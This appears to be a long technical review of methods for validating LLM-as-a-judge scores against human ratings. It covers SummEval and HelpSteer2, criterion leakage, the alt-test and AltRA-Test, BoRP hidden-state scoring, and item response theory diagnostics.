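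The scale in G-Eval's prompt probably explains some of the disagreement with the experts. A 3 means that the summary has "few or no errors", which covers most of SummEval's summaries. A judge that follows the prompt closely therefore has to give the same score to summaries that the experts rated 4 and 5.

Chehbouni and colleagues compared the fluency prompts from three studies, including G-Eval. Another group reused the form's wording but described one star as "disfluency", which is a term for a speech disorder, not for badly written text. A third group didn't define fluency, and one of its prompts asked which of two summaries was more fluent "relative to the passage", although fluency does not depend on the article. None of the three groups showed the judge five summaries together, as the raters had seen them.

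### What a correlation leaves open

Chehbouni and colleagues argue more generally from such cases that agreement with human scores (convergent validity), which most early studies of LLM judges relied on, is worth little if the human scores are not valid themselves. They see reason for doubt in vague definitions and unclear instructions, and they cite work showing that a judge's correlation with human scores can look artificially high when the raters are very uncertain.

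A correlation is also weak evidence of other kinds of validity. A score has discriminant validity if it doesn't pick up other criteria, and content validity if it covers everything its own criterion includes. For example, a relevance judge that penalised redundancy but ignored missing information might correlate fairly well with the experts while measuring only half of the criterion.

Researchers can partly fix this by giving the judge the same instructions, scale and groups of summaries that the raters had. Chiang and Lee recommend using the same instructions, and both their fluency result and the drop in G-Eval's correlations without the description support this. At the very least, it would then be harder to blame a low correlation on the judge and the raters having different tasks.

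Evidence is mixed on whether better definitions help. Chaudhary and colleagues compared a prompt that left Gemini 1 to interpret each criterion itself with one that paraphrased the definitions in the SummEval paper. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha.

| Prompt | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No definition | 0.42 | −0.37 | −0.49 | 0.43 |
| Paraphrased definition | 0.29 | −0.15 | −0.48 | 0.37 |

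The definitions lowered agreement on coherence and relevance, raised it on consistency and barely changed it on fluency. But the raters' form had different wording, so this is not a clean test of matching their instructions. The experts also gave mostly 5s on consistency and fluency, so a very strict judge could get a negative alpha on both even if it ranked the summaries well.

The paper is also unclear about which ratings it compared. It describes an alpha for three experts and the model together, but with four raters alpha cannot fall much below −0.33. The fluency figures are lower than this limit allows, so they must compare Gemini with a single human score for each summary.

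Good instructions also cannot make poor human scores valid, and they help only if the judge follows them.

### When one criterion leaks into another

Hu and colleagues tested whether judges follow the definitions they receive, because GPT-3.5's results on SummEval made them suspect otherwise. When GPT-3.5 rated fluency or relevance, its scores sometimes correlated more closely with the experts' scores for a different criterion than with their scores for the one it was rating. Its scores for the four criteria also mostly correlated with one another more strongly than the experts' scores did. In its written analyses, GPT-3.5 brought in qualities it was not supposed to be rating.

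SummEval alone cannot show how much of this is confusion, because a bad summary often has several faults at once. So Hu and colleagues took 1,000 good texts, including summaries of news and dialogue, and damaged each in 18 ways. Each change was meant to affect one criterion and any broader criterion that includes it. GPT-4 wrote both the original texts and the damaged versions, and the researchers checked a sample. Forty people also judged which criteria each change should affect. With detailed definitions, their judgments matched the researchers' expectations in 94.4% of cases.

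GPT-3.5 then scored every version on 11 criteria. The table shows how many points its average score fell after some of the changes. Faithfulness is close to SummEval's consistency, and informativeness corresponds to the part of relevance that concerns missing content.

| Change to the text | Fluency | Coherence | Faithfulness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 1.16 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
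| Repeated wording | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Sentences in a different order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| A sentence deleted | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Unsupported details added | 0.27 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0.23 |
| Facts that contradict the source | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.49 | 2.52 |

GPT-3.5 scored a text 2.80 points lower for fluency when it contradicted the source, even though its sentences were still grammatical. Spelling mistakes lowered the fluency score only slightly more. GPT-3.5 seems to have lowered every score when a text had a factual conflict with its source.

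It also missed faults. In one example, the reordered summary opens with "Josh will call Brian after work to talk about it", before the reader knows what "it" is. Such reordering lowered coherence scores by only 0.15 points on average. Repetition barely affected fluency scores, although the definition explicitly ruled it out. The human annotators tended to overlook repetition too.

The coherence result casts doubt on GPT-3.5's SummEval score for coherence, which was its best criterion in the same paper, with a Pearson correlation of 0.58. If GPT-3.5 hardly detects when sentences are in the wrong order, much of that correlation may come from other qualities that tend to accompany coherence. However, some SummEval summaries are far more garbled than the reordered texts, so GPT-3.5 may still detect severe incoherence.

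Older metrics have the same problem. ROUGE-1, for example, correlates fairly well with SummEval's fluency scores at the system level, although it does not check grammar. *Re-Examining Summarization Evaluation across Multiple Quality Criteria* (Ernst, Shapira and colleagues, 2023) showed that some of the high correlations found in datasets with several criteria are spurious.

A stronger model did not solve the problem. On a fifth of the data, GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at detecting the faults it was supposed to penalise, but worse at ignoring the others. Prometheus, an open model trained to evaluate text, hardly distinguished between the criteria. These models are old and a newer one might do better, but a higher correlation on SummEval would not be enough to show that it did.

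Hu and colleagues also tried to fix the confusion with better prompts. They compared five levels of detail in the definitions, from the criterion's name alone to a description of every score. GPT-3.5 behaved much the same with all of them, although more detailed definitions made its scores for different criteria somewhat less alike. It apparently relied mainly on what it already associated with words such as "fluency". Telling the judge to consider only the stated criterion brought slight, unstable gains. Having it check its own evaluation or showing it the definitions of the other criteria did not reliably help either.

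This limits how much it helps to give the judge the same instructions as the human annotators. A researcher can remove the wrong scale from a prompt but can't remove the judge's own idea of fluency. To check whether that idea distorts the results, the researcher can correlate the judge's scores for each criterion with the human scores for all four criteria. If the judge's fluency scores correlate more strongly with human relevance scores than with human fluency scores, the judge is probably rating something other than fluency.

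### Do summaries from 2017 to 2019 still test a judge?

People now mostly want judges to rate text by modern language models, but the systems in SummEval are much weaker. *References Matter* (2025) used Claude 3.5, GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 7B and a small Llama 3 model to summarise 48 documents from GUMSum, a collection that covers 12 genres. Three master's students in computational linguistics rated the summaries on SummEval's four criteria. The table compares the range of systems' average scores in the two datasets.

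| Criterion | SummEval systems | Language models on GUMSum |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 2.28 to 4.18 | 4.42 to 4.75 |
| Consistency | 3.27 to 4.99 | 4.14 to 4.61 |
| Fluency | 3.65 to 4.94 | 4.68 to 4.82 |
| Relevance | 3.15 to 4.27 | 4.07 to 4.26 |

The weakest language model on GUMSum scored higher on coherence than the best SummEval system. The gap between the best and worst systems was 0.33 points on GUMSum and 1.90 on SummEval. Different people rated the two datasets, so the levels are only roughly comparable. GUMSum summaries are one sentence long, so their coherence scores don't measure whether one sentence builds on another. Still, separating GPT-2 from BART on SummEval does not show that a judge can separate Claude from GPT-4o.

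The same study found that ROUGE, BertScore and similar metrics generally had lower correlations with human scores on GUMSum than on SummEval, and the GUMSum correlations were often close to zero. This fits earlier evidence that metrics become less accurate as the texts improve. LLM judges may also become less accurate, but *References Matter* tested only metrics that compare a summary with a human-written one.

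The SummEval systems that scored highest on consistency copied most of their text, while modern models usually rephrase. Liu and colleagues tested G-Eval on two sets of summaries with human ratings for factual consistency. The CNN/DailyMail set contained a lot of copying, and the XSum set contained much more rewording. G-Eval with GPT-4 had a Spearman correlation with the human ratings of 0.69 on the first set and 0.54 on the second. For BARTScore, an older metric based on the probability a language model assigns to the summary, the correlation fell from 0.68 to 0.16. The two evaluators did about equally well on the copied text, which is the kind SummEval mostly contains.

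A judge could do well on SummEval and still be strongly biased towards text by modern language models, because SummEval doesn't test for this. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4 for this bias on another dataset, in which people had compared summaries by freelance writers with summaries by GPT-3.5. On average, GPT-4 gave the GPT-3.5 summaries higher scores even where people had preferred the human ones. This is weak evidence of bias, because the human raters hardly agreed with one another (alpha was 0.07).

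#### Have the judges seen the answers?

SummEval's human scores have been public since 2020, and there are copies elsewhere, including in G-Eval's code repository, from which Chiang and Lee downloaded the articles, summaries and ratings. The training data of a model trained on web text may therefore include the scores that researchers later use to test it. Training on the articles alone would matter less, since a judge receives the article anyway.

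Several studies have found that language models memorise parts of popular benchmarks. Chehbouni and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had thoroughly investigated how much this inflates the results of LLM judges. *References Matter* reports no signs of memorisation in the four models it used, but it did not include a controlled test.

The judges tested here are unlikely to have memorised the experts' scores wholesale, because a model that could recall them should reach a correlation far above the 0.4 to 0.6 that GPT-4 and Phi-4 mostly achieved. Partial exposure is harder to rule out, because it might raise a correlation by only a few hundredths, about as much as many of the improvements that researchers report. Researchers could test for exposure directly by having people use the SummEval form to score new summaries of articles published after the judge's training data ends, then comparing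 the judge's correlations on the old and new summaries.

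## Can a judge replace a SummEval annotator?

A judge's correlation with human scores is not enough to decide whether it can replace a person, because there is no agreed threshold and a single expert would not correlate perfectly with other experts either. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes comparing the judge with individual human raters. In this "alt-test", a judge can replace a rater if its scores are about as close to the remaining raters' scores as that rater's were.

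### How the alt-test works

With SummEval's three experts, the researcher first leaves out expert A. For every summary, the researcher then measures how far the judge's score is from the scores of B and C, and how far A's score is from them:

distance = √( Σ(x − hₖ)² / (m − 1) )

Here x is the score from the judge or the expert left out, the hₖ are the other experts' scores, and m is the number of experts. If experts B and C both gave a summary a 5, a judge that gave it a 4 has a distance of 1, and expert A, the one left out, has a distance of 0 if A also gave it a 5.

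The researcher then calculates p, the share of summaries on which the judge is at least as close as A, and q, the share on which A is at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both, so p and q can add up to more than 1.

The judge wins against A if p is significantly greater than q − ε. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of the judge. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 when the humans are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. The test statistic is

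t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

where d = q − p, s is the standard deviation of the difference across summaries, and n is the number of summaries. A large negative t favours the judge.

The researcher repeats this for B and C and applies a correction for running several tests at once. Two results come out:

- winning rate: ω = (experts the judge wins against) / m
- average advantage probability: ρ = (p for A + p for B + p for C) / 3

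A judge passes if ω is at least 0.5. With three experts, ω can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so Calderon and colleagues recommend ρ for comparing judges. A judge that always returned the average of the experts' scores would have a ρ of 1.

The outcome depends heavily on ε. When Calderon and colleagues varied it for four judges on ten datasets, the judges failed almost everywhere below 0.05 and passed almost everywhere above 0.3, with SummEval as the main exception. A judge that passes at 0.2 may still be somewhat worse than an expert, but by no more than the researcher has decided to accept.

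### The results on SummEval

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on all 1,600 summaries, with ε set to 0.2. They used the wording of the raters' form in their prompt and requested all four scores at once. Each cell shows the average Pearson correlation with the experts, then ρ, then ω.

| Judge | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.38 / 0.64 / 0.67 | 0.54 / 0.51 / 0 | 0.31 / 0.16 / 0 | 0.34 / 0.54 / 0 |
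| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.40 / 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.59 / 0.32 / 0 | 0.19 / 0.15 / 0 | 0.34 / 0.63 / 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 / 0.75 / 1.0 | 0.62 / 0.44 / 0 | 0.43 / 0.21 / 0 | 0.37 / 0.50 / 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.42 / 0.75 / 1.0 | 0.53 / 0.46 / 0 | 0.36 / 0.21 / 0 | 0.42 / 0.76 / 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (small) | 0.36 / 0.70 / 1.0 | 0.52 / 0.68 / 0 | 0.26 / 0.20 / 0 | 0.38 / 0.74 / 1.0 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.17 / 0.58 / 0.33 | 0.10 / 0.87 / 1.0 | 0.16 / 0.48 / 0 | 0.16 / 0.56 / 0.33 |

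Five of the six judges pass on coherence. According to the paper's text, most also pass on relevance, but its table shows only three passing. On fluency, no judge wins against any expert.

The consistency results look backwards, because in 13 of the 15 possible pairs of judges, the one with the higher correlation has the lower ρ. GPT-4o has the highest correlation, 0.62, but does not win against any of the three experts. Mistral wins against all three with a correlation of only 0.10.

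### Why the weakest judge passed

The likely cause is that most of the experts gave 5 for consistency on 89% of the summaries. Mistral gave 5 to 97% of the summaries, so it would usually match the experts even if its scores had nothing to do with what the summaries said.

The other judges' results support this explanation. Llama 3.1 gave 58% of summaries a 5, Gemini 1.5 Flash 39%, GPT-4o 34%, GPT-4o mini 31% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 18%. Their values of ρ fall in almost the same order, from 0.68 to 0.32. Across all six judges, the correlation between the share of 5s and ρ is 0.99.

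A judge that gave every summary a 5 would pass, as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge. It would be at least as close to the other experts as the expert left out on at least 89% of summaries, so q − p could not exceed 0.11, which is within the allowance of 0.2.

Fluency scores are just as lopsided, with a majority score of 5 for 88% of summaries, but none of the judges gave mostly 5s. GPT-4o gave a 5 to 3% of summaries and a 3 or 4 to 87%. Even Mistral, which had the highest ρ, gave a 5 to only 37%. The judges' failures on fluency and Mistral's success on consistency therefore seem to have the same cause, which is how often a judge gives a 5.

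#### An example with ten summaries

The invented scores below show the same reversal. The strict judge scores nearly every summary one point too low, while the lenient judge misses the one bad summary.

| Summary | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 (each) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The strict judge's scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.99 with the experts' averages. The lenient judge's correlation is exactly 0.

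In the alt-test, whichever expert is left out, the strict judge is further from the other two than that expert is on every summary except summary 9, where it ties. Its p is 0.1 and its q is 1, so it loses to all three experts and has a ρ of 0.1. The lenient judge ties on summaries 1 to 9 and loses only on summary 10. Its p is 0.9 and its q is 1, and the difference of 0.1 is within the allowance. Ten summaries are too few for a significant result, but if 100 summaries followed the same pattern, t would be −3.3 for each expert and the lenient judge would have a winning rate of 1.

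Adding one point to each of the strict judge's scores would raise its ρ from 0.1 to 1. No such adjustment would help the lenient judge, because its scores contain no information about which summary is bad.

#### Possible corrections

Calderon and colleagues suggest weighting each summary by the inverse of how common its majority score is. In the example, summary 10 would count as much as the other nine together (if summary 9 is treated as a 5). The lenient judge would fail because its p would fall from 0.9 to 0.5. The strict judge would also fail, since weighting doesn't correct its severity.

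The weights also make the result less certain. The paper gives a formula for the effective number of summaries, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each summary's weight. With the published distribution of consistency scores, the effective number would be only about 220 for SummEval's 1,600 summaries and about 14 for a sample of 100. A criterion as skewed as consistency needs more than the 50 to 100 texts that Calderon and colleagues generally recommend for the alt-test.

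The paper suggests that researchers who care about order rather than exact scores replace every rater's scores with ranks. The strict judge's ranks would then match those of experts A and B exactly, and the judge would pass.

Showing the judge rated examples is another way to correct its scoring standard. With four examples in the prompt, GPT-4o mini's share of 5s rose from 31% to 84% on consistency and from 1% to 64% on fluency. In repeated samples of 100 ratings drawn from all four criteria, its average winning rate rose from 0 to 0.77. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rose from 0 to 0.59, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash improved but fell short of 0.5. Having the judges reason step by step barely helped, with winning rates of 0.03 at most.

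GPT-4o mini's correlation also rose with the examples, from 0.49 to 0.60, but these figures pool the four criteria. Given the published distributions, a judge that gave every summary the average score for each criterion would reach a pooled correlation of about 0.5. The examples may have taught the model mainly that consistency and fluency scores are high, rather than how to tell summaries apart.

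### Which measure fits which purpose

The alt-test suits researchers who want to combine a judge's unadjusted scores with human scores. Correlation is a better fit for ranking summaries or picking out the worst ones.

Consistency scores are usually used to find the few summaries that misstate the facts. Mistral's pass is no evidence that it can do this, and GPT-4o would be the better choice despite its winning rate of 0. Coherence scores are spread over the whole scale, so it is harder for a judge to pass by repeating one score. GPT-4o has the highest correlation on coherence and shares the highest ρ, which is good reason to use it there if an allowance of 0.2 is acceptable.

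A researcher can detect the problem by publishing the distribution of the judge's scores next to that of the human scores. Calderon and colleagues also recommend reporting how well the human raters agree and explaining the choice of ε.

### Experts who were not independent

The alt-test assumes that the experts scored independently. SummEval's experts could see one another's scores when they revised their largest disagreements, so the expert left out may be close to the other two partly because of having seen their scores. The judge was not given those scores, which makes the test harder for most judges. The revisions may make the test easier for a judge that always gives 5, because an expert who gave a 2 when the other two gave 5s could change it to a 5.

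The second round probably affected the alt-test less than Krippendorff's alpha, which gives large gaps extra weight. The alt-test counts each summary once, so if the experts revised their scores for 5% of the summaries, p and q could each change by at most 0.05. The second round is very unlikely to explain the fluency result, where GPT-4o was further from the other experts than the left-out expert was on 79% of summaries.

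The same question applies to other summarisation datasets. In *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024), a second round raised the average alpha for summaries of product reviews from 0.50 to 0.80. In *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), alpha rose from 0.70 to 0.86, and the paper attributes the improvement on relevance to fuller guidelines. Raters who are given better guidelines are still independent, unless they also see a colleague's score. For SummEval, the cleanest solution would be to run the alt-test on the first-round scores or on ratings by new experts who work alone.

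### AltRA-Test: when texts do not share raters

The alt-test also requires each rater to score many texts. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people rated only ten pairs each. The tests for individual raters were far too weak for the winning rate to be meaningful, so the researchers used only ρ. HelpSteer2 has a similar problem, since its roughly 1,000 raters scored an average of about 70 responses each. To run the alt-test on it, a researcher would need to know who gave each rating, run the judge on most of the 21,362 responses and carry out about 1,000 significance tests.

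Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, offer an alternative, published in November 2026, that needs at least three human scores per text but not the raters' identities. It has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of texts, with repeats allowed, and three human scores for each text.
2. Make a copy in which the judge's score replaces one of the three human scores, chosen at random.
3. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human scores and for the mixed scores.
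4. Repeat many times (300 in their experiments). The judge passes if the mixed alpha stays within a set margin of the human alpha in at least 95% of the samples.

For panels of three, the margin is 0.1 × (1 − human alpha). If the human alpha is 0.60, replacing one human score with the judge's may lower alpha by at most 0.04. The margin is wider when people disagree more, so an uninformative judge can pass if the human scores are close to random. In simulations, a judge that gave random scores never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but usually passed when it was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues therefore advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2.

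Because alpha corrects for chance, a judge gains little by repeating the most common score. A simulated judge that did so passed in at most 32% of runs, and only when human agreement was near zero. In the ten-summary example, the human alpha is 0.96, and it falls to about 0.69 with the strict judge and 0.45 with the lenient one. Both judges fail, but the strict judge, which found the bad summary, now scores higher.

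Omar and colleagues ran both tests on 300 SummEval summaries, using each judge's best prompt and an ε of 0.1 for the alt-test. They treat the dataset as a single rating of summary quality and do not specify the criterion. Of 11 judges, six passed the alt-test, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash (both 2026) passed AltRA-Test. Four small open models (Qwen3 8B and 14B, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B) passed only the alt-test. These models may have benefited from repeating common scores, as Mistral did, but the paper does not give their score distributions.

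Some evidence suggests that the stricter verdicts are right. In simulations with known true labels, AltRA-Test accepted more of the judges that were better than the humans than the alt-test did, at the same rate of wrong acceptances. On one real image dataset with correct labels, it accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. But the test cannot detect errors that the judge shares with the human raters.

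#### Would this make HelpSteer2 testable?

The test could in principle be used on HelpSteer2, which has at least three ratings per response. In simulations, the test worked just as well when each rater scored only one text. A researcher would need the individual ratings, since the published scores are rounded averages. Omar and colleagues did not include HelpSteer2 among their 20 datasets. The original HelpSteer has only one rating per response, so neither test can be used on it.

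The researcher would also have to decide which ratings to use. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings of each response that were closest together, so the judge would be compared with ratings selected for agreement. If alpha is similar to the published kappa of 0.791 for helpfulness, the margin would be only about 0.02. The ratings from the initial collection would better represent a typical rater, but their kappa for coherence was 0.169, below the recommended minimum of 0.2.

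## Scoring LLM judges on HelpSteer2

SummEval's four criteria are all evaluative, so a judge with only a vague idea of a criterion can still do fairly well by giving better summaries higher scores. That strategy fails for two of HelpSteer2's attributes, complexity and verbosity, which are descriptive. Three studies from 2026 used HelpSteer2's attributes to test language models as evaluators. Two of them compared the models' scores with human ratings and got nearly opposite results for complexity.

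### BoRP: reading a score without asking for one

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BoRP*, looked for a cheap way to score all the conversations that people have with Alibaba's assistants. A prompted judge writes its score as text. BoRP instead estimates the score from the model's hidden state, the long list of numbers with which the model represents a text internally. It works in three steps:

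1. Give the model the judge prompt twice, once with the score 5 already filled in and once with the score 1, and record the hidden state each time.
2. Subtract one hidden state from the other. The conversation is the same in both, so most of what reflects its topic and wording cancels out.
3. Use regression to find the combinations of these differences that best track human scores, and turn them into a score from 1 to 5.

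The third step needs human ratings. For HelpSteer2, Sun and colleagues trained on 1,200 samples each for correctness and verbosity and 500 each for coherence and complexity. They tested on 150 samples for correctness, 346 for verbosity and 50 each for coherence and complexity. They did not test helpfulness. All the samples come from conversations with several turns, and they balanced the samples so that each score occurs about equally often. They describe the human scores as aggregated to the session level, although HelpSteer2's raters scored only the final reply.

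The prompted judges were Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-Max, both Alibaba models from 2025, and M-Prometheus, a 2025 model trained to evaluate text. On verbosity, Qwen3-Max received the official HelpSteer2 score descriptions, shifted from a 0-to-4 to a 1-to-5 scale. M-Prometheus received descriptions that Qwen3-Max had written from examples of high- and low-scoring responses. Each cell gives the Pearson correlation with human scores, then Krippendorff's alpha.

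| Evaluator | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 0.33 / 0.13 | 0.22 / 0.22 | 0.41 / 0.29 | 0.45 / 0.33 |
| Qwen3-Max, prompted | 0.43 / 0.40 | 0.46 / 0.39 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.62 / 0.15 |
| M-Prometheus (built on Qwen2.5-14B) | 0.28 / 0.28 | 0.53 / 0.52 | 0.66 / 0.61 | 0.56 / 0.24 |
| BoRP with Qwen2.5-14B | 0.37 / 0.36 | 0.56 / 0.47 | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.68 / 0.65 |
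| BoRP with Qwen3-14B | 0.55 / 0.50 | 0.57 / 0.54 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.70 / 0.70 |

On complexity, Qwen3-Max did as well as BoRP without learning from any human ratings. On verbosity, it ranked responses fairly well, but its alpha was only 0.15.

The coherence and complexity figures are very uncertain. With 50 samples, a correlation of 0.46 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.21 to 0.65. Sun and colleagues note that M-Prometheus had a higher alpha on coherence than BoRP with the same underlying model (0.52 against 0.47), and suggest that judging coherence requires explicit step-by-step reasoning, which M-Prometheus writes out. But BoRP had the higher Pearson correlation, and both differences are well within the margin of error.

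### Is the verbosity gap a built-in bias?

BoRP with Qwen2.5-14B had an alpha 0.41 higher than M-Prometheus's on verbosity. Sun and colleagues conclude that verbosity bias is intrinsic to judges that write their scores, and that specialised training does not remove it. But BoRP learned from 1,200 human verbosity scores what a 2 or a 4 means to HelpSteer2's raters, while the judges had only the written descriptions. The gap could therefore come mostly from how well each judge's use of the scale matches the raters' (calibration).

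The published figures allow a rough test. For two raters and a large sample, alpha with equal steps between scores works out as

α = (2c − d²/2) / (v₁ + v₂ + d²/2)

where c is the covariance of the two sets of scores, v₁ and v₂ are their variances, and d is the difference between their averages. Human scores spread evenly from 1 to 5 have a variance of 2. If Qwen3-Max's scores had a variance of 1, its Pearson correlation of 0.62 and alpha of 0.15 would imply a d of about 1.5. Sun and colleagues describe its problem as score inflation, so it apparently rated responses about a point and a half too verbose on average.

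Correcting the average and spread of Qwen3-Max's scores would raise its alpha to about its Pearson correlation, 0.62, and shrink BoRP's lead from 0.55 to about 0.08. The same correction would bring M-Prometheus within about 0.09 of BoRP with the same underlying model. A simple correction could therefore remove most of the verbosity gap.

Such a correction estimates only two numbers, a shift and a stretch, but when *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested it on other ratings, the gains were unreliable with fewer than about 40 human-rated texts. BoRP used 1,200, which would be more than enough.

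The correction would not make the judge better at ranking responses. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), calibration changed the overall Kendall correlation from 0.67 to 0.69 on one task and from 0.49 to 0.46 on another. It lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlation on one set of summaries from 0.62 to 0.54 because many 5s became 4s, presumably tying those summaries with ones the judge had originally scored lower. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) adds that calibration needs stable human scores as a target. Changing the judge's scale doesn't help if the raters disagree.

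Other results in the BoRP paper also count against an intrinsic bias. Qwen3-Max was well calibrated on complexity, which is also a descriptive attribute. On 700 of Alibaba's own conversations, which experts had scored for user satisfaction, its alpha was 0.73 and its Pearson correlation was 0.74. Whether a judge writes its reasons before its score also matters. On the same conversations, Qwen2.5-14B had an alpha of 0.57 when it gave only a score but 0.25 when it wrote its reasons first, as M-Prometheus always does.

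The judge prompt may also have contributed. Its examples are about verbosity, with a 5 for a response full of filler and a 1 for an extremely concise one, but it ends with a general rule that borderline cases should score high if they end well and low if they end badly. That rule makes sense for user satisfaction but not for verbosity, and it could push a judge towards high verbosity scores for good responses. Replacing only the score descriptions with ones Qwen3-Max had written itself slightly raised that model's alpha on verbosity, from 0.15 to 0.22, and its correlation, from 0.62 to 0.66.

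"Verbosity bias" usually means that a judge prefers longer answers. A judge that rates responses as more verbose than they are has a different fault, and may not prefer long responses at all. The BoRP results show that Qwen3-Max applied the wrong standard to verbosity, but they don't show that a prompted judge can't avoid this error.

### How the item response study measures a judge

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* takes its method from educational testing, which estimates a student's ability from answers to several questions. It treats each text as a student and each version of the judge prompt as a question. The researchers used four prompt versions (the original and three with small changes such as typos) and seven judges from 2024 and 2025, all set to suppress random variation.

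Their statistical model, the graded response model, assumes that each text has an underlying quality θ, as the judge sees it. The probability that the judge gives the text a score of k or higher is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − bₖ)))

The threshold bₖ is the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving a score of k or higher. The parameter a measures how sharply the prompt separates good texts from bad ones. For example, suppose a is 2, the threshold for a 4 is 0.5 and the threshold for a 5 is 1.5. A text with a θ of 1 then has a 73% chance of getting at least a 4 and a 27% chance of getting a 5, so its chance of getting exactly a 4 is 46%.

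A text keeps the same θ under all four versions of the prompt, but *a* and the thresholds can vary. The researchers fix the scale by assuming that θ has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then calculate four measures. The first two need no human scores.

Prompt consistency shows whether small changes to the prompt affect how precisely the judge scores. For each version, the researchers group the texts by score, calculate the variance of θ within each group and average the results to get V. They then compare V across the four versions:

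C = (standard deviation of V) / (average of V)

A lower C is better, and the limit is 0.10. But C does not measure whether a text keeps its score. If one version of the prompt raised every score by one point, the groups would contain the same texts, and C would not change.

Marginal reliability compares the spread of the estimated θ values with their uncertainty:

ρ = variance of estimates / (variance of estimates + average uncertainty)

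The uncertainty is the variance that remains in each text's θ after the model has seen its scores. The minimum for ρ is 0.70.

The other two measures compare the judge with people. The breadth ratio uses the gap in median θ between the texts with the highest score and those with the lowest:

breadth ratio = judge's gap / human gap

A ratio near 1 means that the judge sees about as much difference between the best and worst texts as people do.

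The last measure is the distance between the judge's θ values and those estimated from human scores. With equal numbers of values, it amounts to sorting each set from lowest to highest, pairing the values in that order and averaging the gaps:

D = average of |judge's i-th lowest θ − human i-th lowest θ|

The researchers call this measure human alignment, but it doesn't depend on which text each value belongs to. Suppose people's θ values for texts A, B and C are −1, 0 and 1, and the judge's are 1, 0 and −1. The distance is 0, even though the judge ranks the texts in the opposite order.

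The researchers also take a large distance with a breadth ratio near 1 as a sign that the judge is too strict or too lenient. That is doubtful, because the model fixes the average of θ at about 0 for every judge. If a judge scores everything a point too low, the model adjusts that judge's thresholds rather than lowering its θ values.

### Close to people on coherence, but unreliable

On HelpSteer2, the seven judges were closest to people on coherence, with an average distance of 0.21, compared with 0.31 to 0.36 for the other four attributes. But coherence also had the lowest marginal reliability (0.40 to 0.68), and every judge fell below the minimum. Every judge also exceeded the 0.10 limit for prompt consistency.

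Under the study's rule, researchers should compare a judge with people only after it passes both reliability tests. No judge passed both on coherence, so the small distances between judges and people on that attribute should not count as evidence of agreement. The paper nevertheless presents coherence as the attribute on which judges align most closely with people. Over the whole dataset, only four of the 35 combinations of judge and attribute passed both tests: Gemini 2.5 Flash on helpfulness and correctness, and GPT-4o on helpfulness and verbosity.

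Low reliability may have caused the small distances. When scores contain little information about θ, the model's estimates stay close to the assumed average of 0. Most human coherence scores in HelpSteer2 are 3 or 4, so the estimates based on them are probably bunched near the middle too. Two sets of values bunched around the same average will be close together even if the judge and the raters disagree about individual responses.

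The breadth ratio can mislead in the same way. On verbosity, it was 1.02 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.99 for Qwen3-30B, which the researchers count as near-human. But the judges' verbosity scores had Pearson correlations of only 0.21 and 0.18 with human scores.

### On SummEval, the reliability test rejects the best judge

The researchers' table shows marginal reliability on SummEval between 0.81 and 0.94 for relevance, fluency and coherence, but as low as 0.55 for consistency. In their text, they give only the higher range and describe reliability as consistently high. The judges with low reliability on consistency were also the ones that agreed best with people.

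| Judge | Marginal reliability | Pearson correlation | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.12 |

Alpha falls at every step as reliability rises, probably because SummEval's experts gave most summaries a 5 for consistency. A judge that also gives mostly 5s agrees with the experts, but its scores contain little information about which summaries are better, so the model cannot estimate θ precisely. A judge that spreads its scores out gets a high reliability and a low alpha. A researcher following the two-phase rule would discard Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the seven judges by both measures of agreement, and keep GPT-4o.

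The rule works better for coherence on HelpSteer2, where the more reliable judges' scores also tended to correlate better with human ratings. Marginal reliability helps detect a judge whose scores contain little information, but it can't distinguish a poor judge from a good one scoring texts that really are nearly alike.

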